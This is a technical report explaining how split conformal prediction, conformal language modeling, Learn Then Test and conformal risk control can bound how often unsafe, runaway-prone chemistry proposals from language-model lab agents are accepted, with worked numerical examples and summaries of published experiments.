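# Conformal prediction and risk control for language-model experiment proposals

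## Language models as experiment proposers, and what conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching an error rate to a predictive model's output. It uses a sample of past cases with known answers and requires no assumption about how the model works or how accurate it is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) credits the most common version, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Conformal risk control extends the method by letting the user bound the average of some measure of harm instead of the rate of wrong predictions.

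The predictions here are about chemistry experiments that a language model has suggested. Some of the suggested conditions will make a mixture overheat or decompose. A laboratory cannot test every suggestion in advance, but it can test a sample of past ones, and conformal methods use the results to limit how often a bad suggestion is accepted.

### The proposer loop

In this report, a proposer is a language model together with its prompt, sampling settings and tools. A proposal is one suggested experiment, including the reagents, amounts, solvent, temperature, time and order of addition. A person gives the proposer a goal, and the proposer looks up information, does some arithmetic and writes a proposal. A robot or a chemist then carries out the experiment, and in many systems the measurements go back to the proposer.

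*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) describes an early example, Coscientist, which was built at Carnegie Mellon University from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A central module received a request such as "Perform multiple Suzuki reactions" (a standard way of joining two carbon fragments). It could then search the web, run Python code, look up hardware documentation, or start the experiment. The experiment could go to a remote robotic laboratory, to a liquid-handling robot on the bench, or to a person as written instructions. In the main demonstration, the system found conditions for two coupling reactions online, chose the starting materials from a rack of stock solutions, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The program used the wrong name for the heating module, which the system corrected after consulting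 the documentation. The protocol then ran, and chemical analysis found both target products.

By September 2026 such loops could run for days. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose user states an objective in plain language. One language-model agent hands the work to a second, which writes a program for a whole campaign, a series of experiments in which earlier results influence later proposals. In that program, most of the conditions are picked by a Bayesian optimizer, a conventional statistical tool that fits a model to the results so far. On a flow-chemistry robot, the best yield rose from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments in five days. The agent chose the first six experiments and the optimizer chose the other 17. Software on the robot's computer rejected conditions that the hardware could not deliver, and a technician had to certify the layout of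 the vials before any chemistry began.

Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) argue in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* that experimental performance should be attributed to the whole system, not to the language model alone, unless tests of the parts show otherwise. The same reasoning applies to hazard, so "proposer" here means the model together with its tools.

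Other laboratories let the language model pick the conditions directly. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues at the University of Liverpool had GPT-5.1 propose batches of 16 catalyst mixtures from a list of 25 components. A mobile robot then prepared and tested the mixtures. Möller and colleagues, summarizing that campaign, report that the model made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. They also report that people are tempted to skip the inspection because the human team spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning across 160 experiments, compared with about one hour for the agent.

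Systems differ widely in how much human checking they retain. According to the survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), AutoLabs requires a person to verify each protocol before it runs, while LLM-RDF uses measured yields to select the next conditions. In the work behind OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), GPT-5.4 found an additive that raised yields for over 80% of the tested substrates, but scientists wrote the prompts and chemists repeated representative reactions by hand, as the trade magazine R&D World reported. Kumar and colleagues grade laboratory autonomy on a five-step scale. At the fourth step, a system selects and executes experiments by itself "within a predefined safe domain", which someone has to define.

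### What makes a proposal unsafe

Many reactions release heat. Normally the cooling system carries it away. If cooling fails, the heat stays in the mixture, and the temperature climbs by roughly

ΔT = c × h / C

where c is the amount of unreacted reagent per kilogram of mixture, h is the heat released per mole and C is the heat capacity of the mixture. The danger comes from a second reaction. Above some temperature the mixture itself starts to decompose, which releases more heat and often gas, and the vessel may burst.

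In a constructed example with no particular substance in mind, a proposal calls for 2 moles of reagent per kilogram, all added at once, at 60 °C. The reaction releases 100 kJ per mole, and the heat capacity is 2 kJ per kilogram per degree. The temperature could therefore rise by 2 × 100 / 2 = 100 degrees, to a worst case of 160 °C. Calorimetry, the laboratory measurement of heat release, has shown that this mixture starts to decompose at 150 °C. Since decomposition can proceed slowly below the measured onset, the laboratory keeps a margin of 30 degrees and labels a proposal unsafe if its worst-case temperature exceeds 120 °C, as this one's does.

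The proposed temperature of 60 °C is mild, and nothing else in the proposal looks extreme. At half the concentration, the worst case would be 110 °C, which is under the limit. At the original concentration, the worst case would be 90 °C if the reagent were added slowly enough to keep the unreacted amount at or below 0.6 moles per kilogram, and if the feed stopped when cooling failed. The hazard depends on the combination of temperature, concentration and how the reagent is added, so omitting a single word such as "dropwise" can make a proposal unsafe.

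### Why a fixed safe region is hard to certify

A chemist could write down the safe region for this one mixture. At 60 °C the unreacted reagent must stay at or below 1.2 moles per kilogram, because reacting that much would heat the mixture by 1.2 × 100 / 2 = 60 degrees, to exactly 120 °C. This is the better approach where the chemistry is fixed, and laboratories already do this. The Liverpool team gave its optimizer a list of permitted components with a maximum total volume, a maximum mass of solids and a rule against combining acid with base. Those limits mainly kept the mixtures practical, but a team could write safety limits in the same form.

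The inequality is harder to apply when the proposer may name any reagent and describe any procedure. Each new combination has its own heat of reaction and decomposition temperature, often unmeasured, so the inequality has to be worked out again each time. The output is also free text, which someone must translate into quantities before any inequality applies. Even when given a permitted region, language models do not reliably stay inside it. EPFL's *An AI capable of doubt can optimize scientific discovery* describes tests in which language models chose experiments directly, without a statistical optimizer, and failure rates ran from 10% to around 80%. The failures included invented chemical structures and suggestions outside the permitted search space. Software can easily catch an out-of-range number, but an omitted instruction about the rate of addition is harder to catch.

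A language model also draws its output at random from a probability distribution, so a chemist who inspects one output learns little about the next. In Coscientist's coupling experiment, the choice of starting material changed between runs, where a run is one complete execution from request to final proposal. Yeow and colleagues restarted their optimizer 20 times from identical inputs and got different batches each time. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated each simulated optimization 20 times. One run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash finished at 9.25 µmol of hydrogen per hour, compared with an average of 20.7 for that model, after the model failed to produce correctly formatted starting points. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026)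 reports similar variation in a neighboring field, where one prompt could lead to anything from complete success to a plausible but wrong result with no visible error.

Finally, the distribution changes when the input changes. The clearest measurement again comes from Liverpool. With ten background files attached to the request, 14 of 20 restarts proposed a particular surfactant; without the files, 4 of 20 did. The model also proposed higher doses without the files, because it often missed a key paper on the nanoscale catalysts in use and took its loadings from literature on the bulk material. In that system, the difference reduced catalyst performance somewhat at most, but in an exothermic reaction, a shift toward higher concentrations can carry a mixture past its limit. This experiment varied the attached files but not the wording of the request. However, Kumar and colleagues list prompt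 wording among the variables that can change measured performance, along with system instructions, model version, tool access and temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is).

A certificate that every proposal this system makes is safe would have to cover all of that. A more modest, statistical approach treats the proposer as a black box and counts how often its proposals go wrong.

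### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose a laboratory has tested n past proposals. For case i, let X be the text of the proposal and Y its worst-case temperature, calculated from calorimetry on a small sample. Before any experiment runs, a hazard model f takes the text and produces an estimate f(X) of the worst-case temperature. This estimate is the score, and a higher score means more danger. It may come from a table of reaction heats, a trained network or another language model. The guarantee holds even if the estimate is bad.

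The user picks a risk tolerance α, the largest error rate that is acceptable, say 0.1. The procedure is then:

1. Fix the hazard model f, without using any of the n cases. These held-out cases are the calibration set.
2. For each calibration case compute R = Y − f(X), the number of degrees by which the estimate fell short. The literature calls R the conformal score, which is not the same thing as the hazard score f(X).
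3. Sort the n values of R. Let k be (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number, written ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and let q be the k-th smallest value. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
4. For a new proposal, report f(X) + q as an upper limit on its worst-case temperature.

The new proposal's true worst-case temperature then lies at or below the reported limit with probability at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the result for a general conformal score, such as R; their first example uses the absolute error, which gives a two-sided interval. (They split n data points into halves for fitting and calibration, so their formula has n/2 where this one has n.) Any score gives a valid limit, but they consider the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because a poor score gives limits too loose to be useful.

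Here is a constructed calibration set of 19 shortfalls, in degrees, already sorted:

−12, −9, −7, −6, −4, −3, −2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 13, 17, 24, 41

A negative number means the hazard model overestimated the temperature. In one case, the model's estimate was 41 degrees too low. A new proposal has an estimated worst-case temperature of 90 °C.

| Risk tolerance α | k = ⌈20(1 − α)⌉ | q | Upper limit for the new proposal |
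| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 16 | 13 | 103 °C |
| 0.10 | 18 | 24 | 114 °C |
| 0.05 | 19 | 41 | 131 °C |
| 0.01 | 20 | infinite | none |

If temperatures above 120 °C are labelled unsafe, a gate (a rule that lets a proposal run or holds it back) would pass this proposal at α = 0.10 and stop it at α = 0.05. At α = 0.01 the formula requires the twentieth smallest of 19 values, which doesn't exist, so the method returns no finite limit. A finite limit requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 cases for α = 0.05, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001. Laboratories that want very small error rates therefore need many tested proposals, however good their hazard model is.

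### The rank argument

To prove this, we consider the new proposal's unknown shortfall together with the 19 known ones. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so the chance that it is among the 18 smallest is 18/20, or 90%. This happens exactly when it is no larger than q, the eighteenth smallest of the original 19. The shortfall therefore stays at or below q, and the true temperature at or below f(X) + q, with probability 90%. For general n, the probability is k/(n + 1), and rounding k up keeps it at 1 − α or more. Ties between values can only raise it.

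The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new case's own place in the ranking. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula gives k = 10, and the tenth smallest shortfall covers a new case with probability 10/11, about 91%. The ninth smallest covers 90% of the past cases, but it covers a new case with probability only 9/11, about 82%.

The argument makes no assumptions about how accurate f is, how the temperatures are distributed or how the language model works. It applies to free text as long as f can turn the text into a number, and to random output because it already treats each case as a random draw. (A related method calibrates whole sets of sampled proposals instead of a limit for one.) The argument depends entirely on the cases being "of the same kind".

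### Exchangeability

The precise term for that phrase is exchangeability. Random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. In the chemistry example, each Z pairs a proposal with its worst-case temperature, and the list must include the new case as well as the calibration cases.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeable variables need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary variables that take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. The variables are dependent, but swapping them does not change their joint distribution.

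A laboratory could come close to exchangeability by collecting the requests its chemists make over some period, drawing 20 at random, running the proposer once on each with the same model version, settings and attached files, and testing 19 of the results. The untested case was then equally likely to be any of the 20. Differences in wording do no harm if the calibration requests vary in the same way as the later ones. But if the 19 cases come from dilute reactions in water and the new request concerns a concentrated exothermic reaction, its shortfall may well be the largest, and the 90% figure has no basis. A new model version also breaks the assumption, as does a campaign in which each proposal depends on earlier results. The formula still produces a limit in all these cases, and nothing in the result shows that the limit is no longer valid.

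### What the marginal guarantee leaves out

Even with perfect exchangeability, the 90% guarantee is marginal. It holds on average over calibration sets and new cases together, not for each prompt, hazard or calibration set.

The averaging over calibration sets matters most when the sample is small, because coverage then varies more from one set to another. A laboratory has one set of 19 cases, and by luck that set may contain unusually small shortfalls. If the cases are independent and the shortfalls vary continuously, the true coverage for a given set follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Its mean is 90%, but about 8% of such sets give a limit that holds for fewer than 80% of future proposals.

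Coverage is an average over new cases, so it can hide failures concentrated in one category. Suppose 90 of every 100 requests concern mild reactions and 10 concern strongly exothermic ones. A limit that holds for all 90 mild reactions and fails for all 10 exothermic ones still meets a 90% coverage guarantee. A laboratory can calibrate each category separately, but at α = 0.05 each category then needs at least 19 calibration cases of its own. When the inputs vary continuously, a useful guarantee for every individual proposal is impossible without further assumptions. The average can also hide failures among the proposals a laboratory decides to run. If 10 of 100 proposals exceed their limits and the laboratory runs only 20, all 10 could be among those 20.

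The method also bounds only how often proposals exceed their reported limits. Calibration doesn't change the language model, which keeps generating the same proposals with the same hazards. Even a hazard model with no predictive value gets a valid limit, but one so high that almost every proposal would have to go to a chemist. The error rate in this basic form also treats a mixture that exceeds its limit by one degree the same as one that exceeds it by a hundred. At α = 0.1, the method permits an average of 100 failures per 1,000 proposals, where a failure is a worst-case temperature above the reported limit.

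## Conformal language modeling and calibrated sets of proposals

A temperature limit like the one just calculated covers a single proposal. A chemist might prefer to see several proposals for the same request, with some assurance that a good one is among them. Conformal prediction's standard tool for this is the prediction set. For example, to sort a photograph into one of 1,000 categories, the method computes a conformal score for every category and keeps the categories whose scores are at or below q. The resulting set contains the true category with probability at least 1 − α.

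This doesn't work for text because there are too many candidates to go through. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time), there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, and many procedures are longer than that. There is also no single true answer, since a chemist can word the same safe procedure in many ways. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, point out that a set guaranteed to contain one particular wording would have to be excessively large.

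### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, avoid the enumeration by letting the language model supply the candidates. They also replace the single true answer with an admission function A, a rule that gives 1 to any response that is good enough and 0 to any other. Their algorithm has three thresholds and runs as follows for each prompt:

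1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is below λ₂, or if its similarity to a response already in the set is above λ₁. Otherwise add it to the set.
3. Stop if the confidence score of the whole set has reached λ₃, or if the model has produced a maximum number of responses. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The algorithm works with any measure of quality and similarity. Quach and colleagues used the model's length-adjusted likelihood for quality and ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, for similarity. ROUGE-L would be a poor choice for chemistry. Two procedures that differ only in the word "dropwise" are near-duplicates by this measure, so the algorithm would probably keep whichever came first, even if it was the dangerous one. To score confidence in the set, they tried the number of samples, the highest quality in the set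 and the sum of the qualities.

A toy case from the paper shows what the stopping rule must achieve. If each sample is acceptable with a known probability p, independently of the others, then k samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. To keep this at or below ε, the algorithm needs k = log ε / log(1 − p), rounded up. With p = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 3.27, so the algorithm needs four samples. In practice p is unknown and differs from prompt to prompt, so the thresholds need calibration.

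### The guarantee and its two error rates

The calibration set consists of past prompts, each with an admission function that can judge any response to it. The guarantee is

P( P(the set contains an acceptable response | calibration set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is the success rate on future prompts once the thresholds are fixed, and the outer probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a laboratory that calibrates once has at least a 95% chance of getting thresholds that work for at least 90% of future prompts. The split conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets, whereas here δ limits the chance of drawing one whose thresholds miss the target success rate. Kladny and colleagues show that this two-level guarantee implies an ordinary marginal guarantee with error rate ε + δ − εδ, which is 14.5% in this example.

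The inner probability is an average over prompts, as in split conformal prediction. Quach and colleagues assume that the prompts are independent draws from one distribution, and they explicitly exclude conversations in which each prompt depends on the last.

### Learn Then Test

Ordinary conformal calibration picks one threshold from a sorted list of scores, but this algorithm has three thresholds that interact. Quach and colleagues therefore use the framework from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which turns the search for thresholds into a series of hypothesis tests.

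Each candidate setting λ = (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃) gets its own null hypothesis, namely that its true failure rate is above ε. The laboratory runs the algorithm with that setting on n calibration prompts and counts the failures m, meaning the prompts whose set contains no acceptable response. The p-value is the probability of seeing m or fewer failures if the true rate were exactly ε:

p = P( Binomial(n, ε) ≤ m )

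A small p-value is evidence that the setting is good enough. Here are the values for a constructed case with 100 prompts and ε = 0.1:

| Failures m | p-value |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.058 |

If the laboratory tests only one setting at δ = 0.05, it can accept up to four failures. Ten failures would match the target rate of 10%, but the test requires a margin because the sample is small.

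Testing many settings raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The procedure therefore has to control the family-wise error rate, the probability that at least one bad setting passes. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing δ by the number of settings and passing a setting only if its p-value is at or below the result. With 20 settings, the limit is 0.0025, which allows two failures in 100. Ten values for each of the three thresholds give 1,000 settings and a limit of 0.00005, which allows no failures.

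Fixed sequence testing is less wasteful. The laboratory orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. A bad setting can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence does, which happens with probability at most δ. The order affects how many settings pass but not the validity of the result. Quach and colleagues used one part of their data to find a promising order and another to test the settings.

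Any setting that passes is safe to use, and the user may choose among them using the same data. Quach and colleagues took the one with the best combination of small sets and few unnecessary samples. If no setting passes, the method abstains and returns no thresholds. This will happen when the model seldom produces an acceptable response within the permitted number of samples, and can also happen when the calibration set is too small.

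### The 2023 experiments

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with at most 20 samples per prompt and δ = 0.05. The models are very weak by current standards. For chest X-ray reports, they trained a small image encoder with GPT-2 to generate the text, and accepted a report if an automatic labeler assigned it the same labels for 14 findings as the radiologist's report. For news summaries, they used T5-XL (about 3 billion parameters) and accepted a summary if it overlapped enough with a human one. For questions from the TriviaQA dataset, they used LLaMA-13B and required an exact match.

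Over 100 random splits of the data, the average failure rate often matched the target and never exceeded it. On trivia, scoring the set by the model's likelihoods produced sets less than half as large on average as those from counting samples. On the longer texts, counting gave competitive set sizes but wasted more samples.

The results depend on what the admission function accepts. In one X-ray example, the algorithm stopped after a report that placed scarring in the wrong lung. The automatic labeler doesn't distinguish left from right, so the report counted as correct. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes the more general criticism that such criteria may still admit incomplete or misleading responses. In chemistry, a labeling rule that ignores the rate of addition would be a similar mistake. However, Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still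 holds if the calibration labels reject some acceptable responses, so a laboratory can label doubtful proposals unsafe without invalidating it.

The 2023 method also requires many labels, since each calibration prompt has up to 20 samples and every one must be judged. Kladny and colleagues calibrate the sampling and filtering steps separately, so an expert can stop judging at the first acceptable sample. On the X-ray task, this cut the average number of judgments per prompt from 20 to 4.2.

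Their paper also contains the closest thing to a chemistry test among the works discussed here. They removed one atom from a drug-like molecule and gave a generative model for molecular graphs up to 40 attempts to put it back. An attempt was acceptable only if it restored the original molecule. With 600 calibration molecules and a permitted error rate of 30%, their method needed 8.6 judgments per molecule, compared with 19.3 for the 2023 method, and returned sets of 9.4 candidates instead of 17.4. About 10% of calibrations failed to give usable thresholds with either method. The generator wasn't a language model, and the task didn't involve procedures or hazards.

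### At least one safe proposal, or only safe proposals

If a laboratory uses this method with "safe" as the admission function, the guarantee applies to whether the set contains at least one safe proposal and does not limit the number of unsafe ones. In the X-ray example above, the algorithm produced three reports, and the first two were unacceptable even by the labeler's standard.

The difference is large. If each sample is safe with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the two probabilities are 1 − 0.4^k and 0.6^k:

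| Samples k | At least one safe | All safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 13.0% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 1.7% |

In the toy calculation, four samples satisfy the guarantee at ε = 0.05, but there is an 87% chance that at least one of them is unsafe. A stricter ε raises that chance because it requires more samples. If a robot picks one of the four at random, the chance of an unsafe experiment is still 40%, the same as with a single sample. The set is useful to someone who can recognize the safe proposal. It is reasonable to expect that for trivia or a draft summary, but much less so for a reaction whose decomposition temperature nobody has measured.

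Real samples for the same request are also less varied than the table assumes. In the extreme case, the model always answers 60% of requests safely and never answers the other 40% safely. Both columns would then stay at 60% however many samples it drew. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls this kind of upper limit on coverage the matchability ceiling. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) designs its calibration to account for the possibility that no sample is correct.

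In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) calibrate predictions of the opposite quantity, the number of responses a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If the first unsafe response is number T, their method gives a lower bound L such that T ≥ L for, say, 90% of prompts. When this bound holds, the first L − 1 responses are all safe. If 1% of responses to a prompt are unsafe and the samples are independent, the best possible bound is L = 11, or ten safe responses. If 40% are unsafe, it is L = 1, which is uninformative because T is always at least 1.

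Davidov and colleagues tested this on offensive language, using about 30 million completions from a small Llama model, judged by an automatic toxicity classifier. The calibrated bounds held at close to the intended 90% rate. Responses to the same prompt may depend on each other in any way, but the prompts must be independent draws. Davidov and colleagues also warn that the 90% rate doesn't apply to a subset of prompts selected for their favorable bounds. This would rule out the obvious use in a laboratory, letting the robot handle only the requests with high bounds.

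### Component selection

The 2023 paper contains a second guarantee, and this one has the form that safety needs. Its purpose was to highlight the trustworthy sentences in a long response. The algorithm splits every response in the set into components, gives each component a confidence score and selects those that reach a threshold γ. A prompt counts as a failure if even one selected component is wrong. Learn Then Test then finds a γ such that

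P( P(every selected component is acceptable | calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ

Nothing in the proof requires a component to be a sentence. A laboratory could treat each whole proposal as one component and define "acceptable" as "safe". The guarantee would then cover every proposal selected for a request. Here is a constructed example. For each of 100 past requests, the laboratory draws four proposals, labels them, and records the estimated worst-case temperature as the hazard score. The gate will let through proposals with scores at or below some threshold. A request fails if an unsafe proposal gets through, so only its lowest-scoring unsafe proposal matters. Suppose the six lowest of these scores, across all 100 requests, are

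71, 78, 84, 88, 93, 97 °C

The laboratory sets α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and tests thresholds upward from 60 °C in steps of 5 °C. At 90 °C, four requests fail and the p-value is 0.024, so the threshold passes. At 95 °C, five requests fail and the p-value is 0.058, so testing stops. The laboratory can be 95% confident that, for at least 90% of future requests, a gate at 90 °C will let no unsafe proposal through, provided the requests come from the same distribution and the laboratory again draws at most four proposals for each.

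A request for which the gate selects nothing counts as a success, so the guarantee does not ensure that the gate's output is useful. The laboratory could also calibrate the sampling thresholds, and Quach and colleagues note that both guarantees then hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ. But the gate may not select the safe proposal that the sampling guarantee provides. If that proposal has a high hazard score, the chemist may still get an empty list.

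### Steps that are safe only separately

Component selection, which the 2023 paper applies to the sentences of a report, can fail for the steps of a chemical procedure because steps from separate safe proposals can be unsafe together. For example, the set might contain two safe proposals for the reaction from the previous section, which has a limit of 120 °C. One uses 1 mole of reagent per kilogram and adds it all at once, for a worst case of 110 °C. The other uses 2 moles per kilogram and adds the reagent slowly, for a worst case of 90 °C. The algorithm pools the components of all responses, so it might select "add all at once" from the first and "2 moles per kilogram" from the second. The combined procedure has a worst case of 160 °C, which is above the limit.

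Selecting components from one proposal at a time doesn't solve the problem either. If the step "add over two hours" has a low confidence score, removing it makes the procedure more dangerous. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but it only covers each component separately.

The same difficulty arises in mathematical reasoning, where a true statement may be useless without the steps that lead to it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires each claim to follow from the prompt, earlier claims and known facts, and uses a graph of these dependencies to decide which claims to keep. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice. They usually would be unavailable for a new reaction. Even with a perfect graph, coherence is the wrong property to check, because a perfectly consistent procedure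 can still cause a reaction to overheat.

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) offers a different remedy. Its method keeps the longest opening stretch of a solution in which every step's risk score is at or below a calibrated threshold, and bounds the probability that this stretch contains an error. The steps may depend on one another in any way because the calibration treats each complete solution as one case. On arithmetic problems with a 5% error limit, the method kept 97.2% of the steps, compared with 95.8% for a rule that accepts or rejects whole solutions. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the figures were 81.6% and 77.9%.

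This could handle some combinations in a procedure, if the label on each step recorded whether the mixture was hazardous after that step and all the earlier ones. But half a mathematical solution is harmless, and half a procedure may end with a vessel full of unreacted reagent and no instruction to cool it. The whole proposal, labeled as a whole, is the safer unit. (When an agent takes many actions in one run, even that unit may be too small.)

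### SAFER

Later work still calibrates sampling but changes other parts of the procedure. In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) criticize many earlier methods for assuming that sampling a model enough times will produce an acceptable answer. Their method has two stages, each with its own error rate.

The first stage calibrates one number of samples to use for every question. For each possible number, it counts the calibration questions left without an acceptable answer and computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true failure rate compatible with that count at confidence 1 − δ. This inverts the binomial test used in Learn Then Test. With four failures among 100 questions and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 8.9%, and with five it is just over 10%. The method takes the smallest number of samples whose bound is at or below α, and abstains if the bound exceeds α even at the maximum number.

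The second stage removes answers the model was uncertain about. It calibrates the cutoff so that, when acceptable answers exist, the probability of removing all of them is at most β. The combined failure rate is then at most α + β − αβ.

Wang and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on general and scientific question answering. On TriviaQA with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the combined limit on the failure rate is 14.5%. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 13.2% of questions on average, and filtering reduced its sets from 7.9 answers to 5.5. With another model and a limit of 3%, an earlier method that ignores unanswerable questions had a failure rate above 6%. Wang and colleagues state the combined limit with confidence 1 − δ. This claim seems too strong, because the filtering stage uses conformal risk control, which bounds an average over calibration sets. The reported spread of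 1.6 percentage points around the 13.2% suggests that some repetitions exceeded 14.5%, though part of that spread is noise in the test questions.

The filter's objective is wrong for safety because its calibration limits the loss of good answers but not the number of bad ones that remain. The set of 5.5 answers therefore still comes with only a guarantee that at least one is good. If the answers were procedures, the filter would not help a robot choose among them.

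### Posterior sampling

In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) calibrate the choice of a single response instead of a set. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto deletes doubtful claims from a finished response, while this one leaves responses intact and changes which one the user is likely to get. Another language model gives each claim a confidence rating, given the claims before it, and the response's score is the product of these ratings. The sampler draws 20 responses, ignores those with a score below a threshold τ, and picks at random from the rest. An explicit refusal to answer is always among the options, and in the experiments it had 10% of the weight before filtering.

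The risk for one prompt at a given threshold follows directly. If a of the 20 responses pass and b of those are wrong, the chance of returning a wrong one is

0.9 × (b / 20) / (0.1 + 0.9 × (a / 20))

With ten passing and two of them wrong, this is 0.09 / 0.55, or 16%, and the sampler refuses 18% of the time. If a stricter threshold removes five of the correct responses and neither of the wrong ones, the risk rises to 28%. Calibration needs a risk that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so the method replaces the risk at each threshold with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the sum of these values over n calibration prompts, plus one, is at most α(n + 1). The expected rate of wrong responses is then at most α. This bound has no separate δ, so it again holds on average over calibration sets.

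The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B to write 682 biographies and solve 500 mathematics problems. GPT-4o rated the claims, and GPT-5.4 provided the labels. Each of ten random splits used 50 prompts for testing and the rest for calibration. The error rate stayed within the target on both tasks. On mathematics, the older deletion method returned incomplete solutions at very high rates once the target for correct responses reached 60%. With posterior sampling, when the model gave a solution, it was complete more often as the target rose. On biographies, posterior sampling produced better responses when it did not refuse, but an automatic judge rated a heavily edited biography above a refusal, so the older method did better overall.

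Of these methods, this one comes closest to what an automated laboratory needs, because its guarantee covers the single complete output that would run. The loss could be 1 if the whole proposal is unsafe and 0 otherwise, which avoids the problem of combined steps. Labeling would be a serious obstacle. Calibration on the mathematics task used 450 problems with 20 solutions each, or 9,000 labels. A language model can label that many mathematics solutions, but a laboratory cannot test that many reactions by calorimetry.

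The sampler also can't find safe proposals that the underlying model hardly ever writes, so for difficult requests it can lower the risk only by refusing. Because a refusal counts as harmless, the share of unsafe proposals among those that run can be higher than α, as with any marginal guarantee. The biography results show a mild version of this effect. Among responses that weren't refusals, the share with no false claims was slightly lower than with the older method, even though both methods met the overall target.

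## Conformal risk control and the decision to run a proposal

Posterior sampling changes which proposal a chemist receives. A gate does not change the proposer, but lets a proposal run only if its hazard score is at or below a threshold t. Conformal risk control sets t with a simple count.

The method comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). It works for any loss (a numerical measure of harm) that has a known maximum and never increases as the setting becomes stricter.

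### The rule for setting the gate

The gate's loss for case i at threshold t is

L_i(t) = 1 if proposal i is unsafe and its score is at or below t, and 0 otherwise

Let U(t) be the number of calibration cases with a loss of 1, meaning the unsafe proposals that a gate at t would let through. The laboratory chooses the largest threshold for which

(1 + U(t)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and rejects everything if no threshold qualifies. (The literature uses a parameter λ that is safer when larger, so its formulas look for the smallest λ.) The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the new proposal, whose label nobody knows yet. The candidate thresholds should come from a list fixed beforehand, such as whole degrees.

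In a constructed example, a laboratory has labeled 199 past proposals and found 40 of them unsafe. The score is the estimated worst-case temperature, and the risk tolerance is 0.05. The rule then requires 1 + U(t) ≤ 200 × 0.05 = 10, so at most nine unsafe calibration proposals may pass. The ten lowest scores among the unsafe proposals are

82, 88, 91, 95, 97, 99, 102, 104, 107, 109 °C

A gate at 108 °C lets nine of them through and a gate at 109 °C lets ten through, so the laboratory sets t = 108 °C.

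| Threshold | Accepted | Accepted and unsafe, U | (1 + U) / 200 | Unsafe share of accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 87 °C | 52 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 90 °C | 60 | 2 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 100 °C | 88 | 6 | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| 108 °C | 110 | 9 | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| 109 °C | 112 | 10 | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 120 °C | 140 | 17 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| no limit | 199 | 40 | 20.5% | 20.1% |

A laboratory that trusted its hazard model would have set the gate at 120 °C, the temperature above which the laboratory labels a proposal unsafe. That gate would have let through 17 unsafe calibration proposals, because the model sometimes underestimates the temperature. Learn Then Test, with δ = 0.05, would be stricter than conformal risk control. It would let through only four unsafe calibration proposals, which would put the gate at 96 °C.

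### Why the bound holds

The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves the general theorem in three steps, which look like this for the gate:

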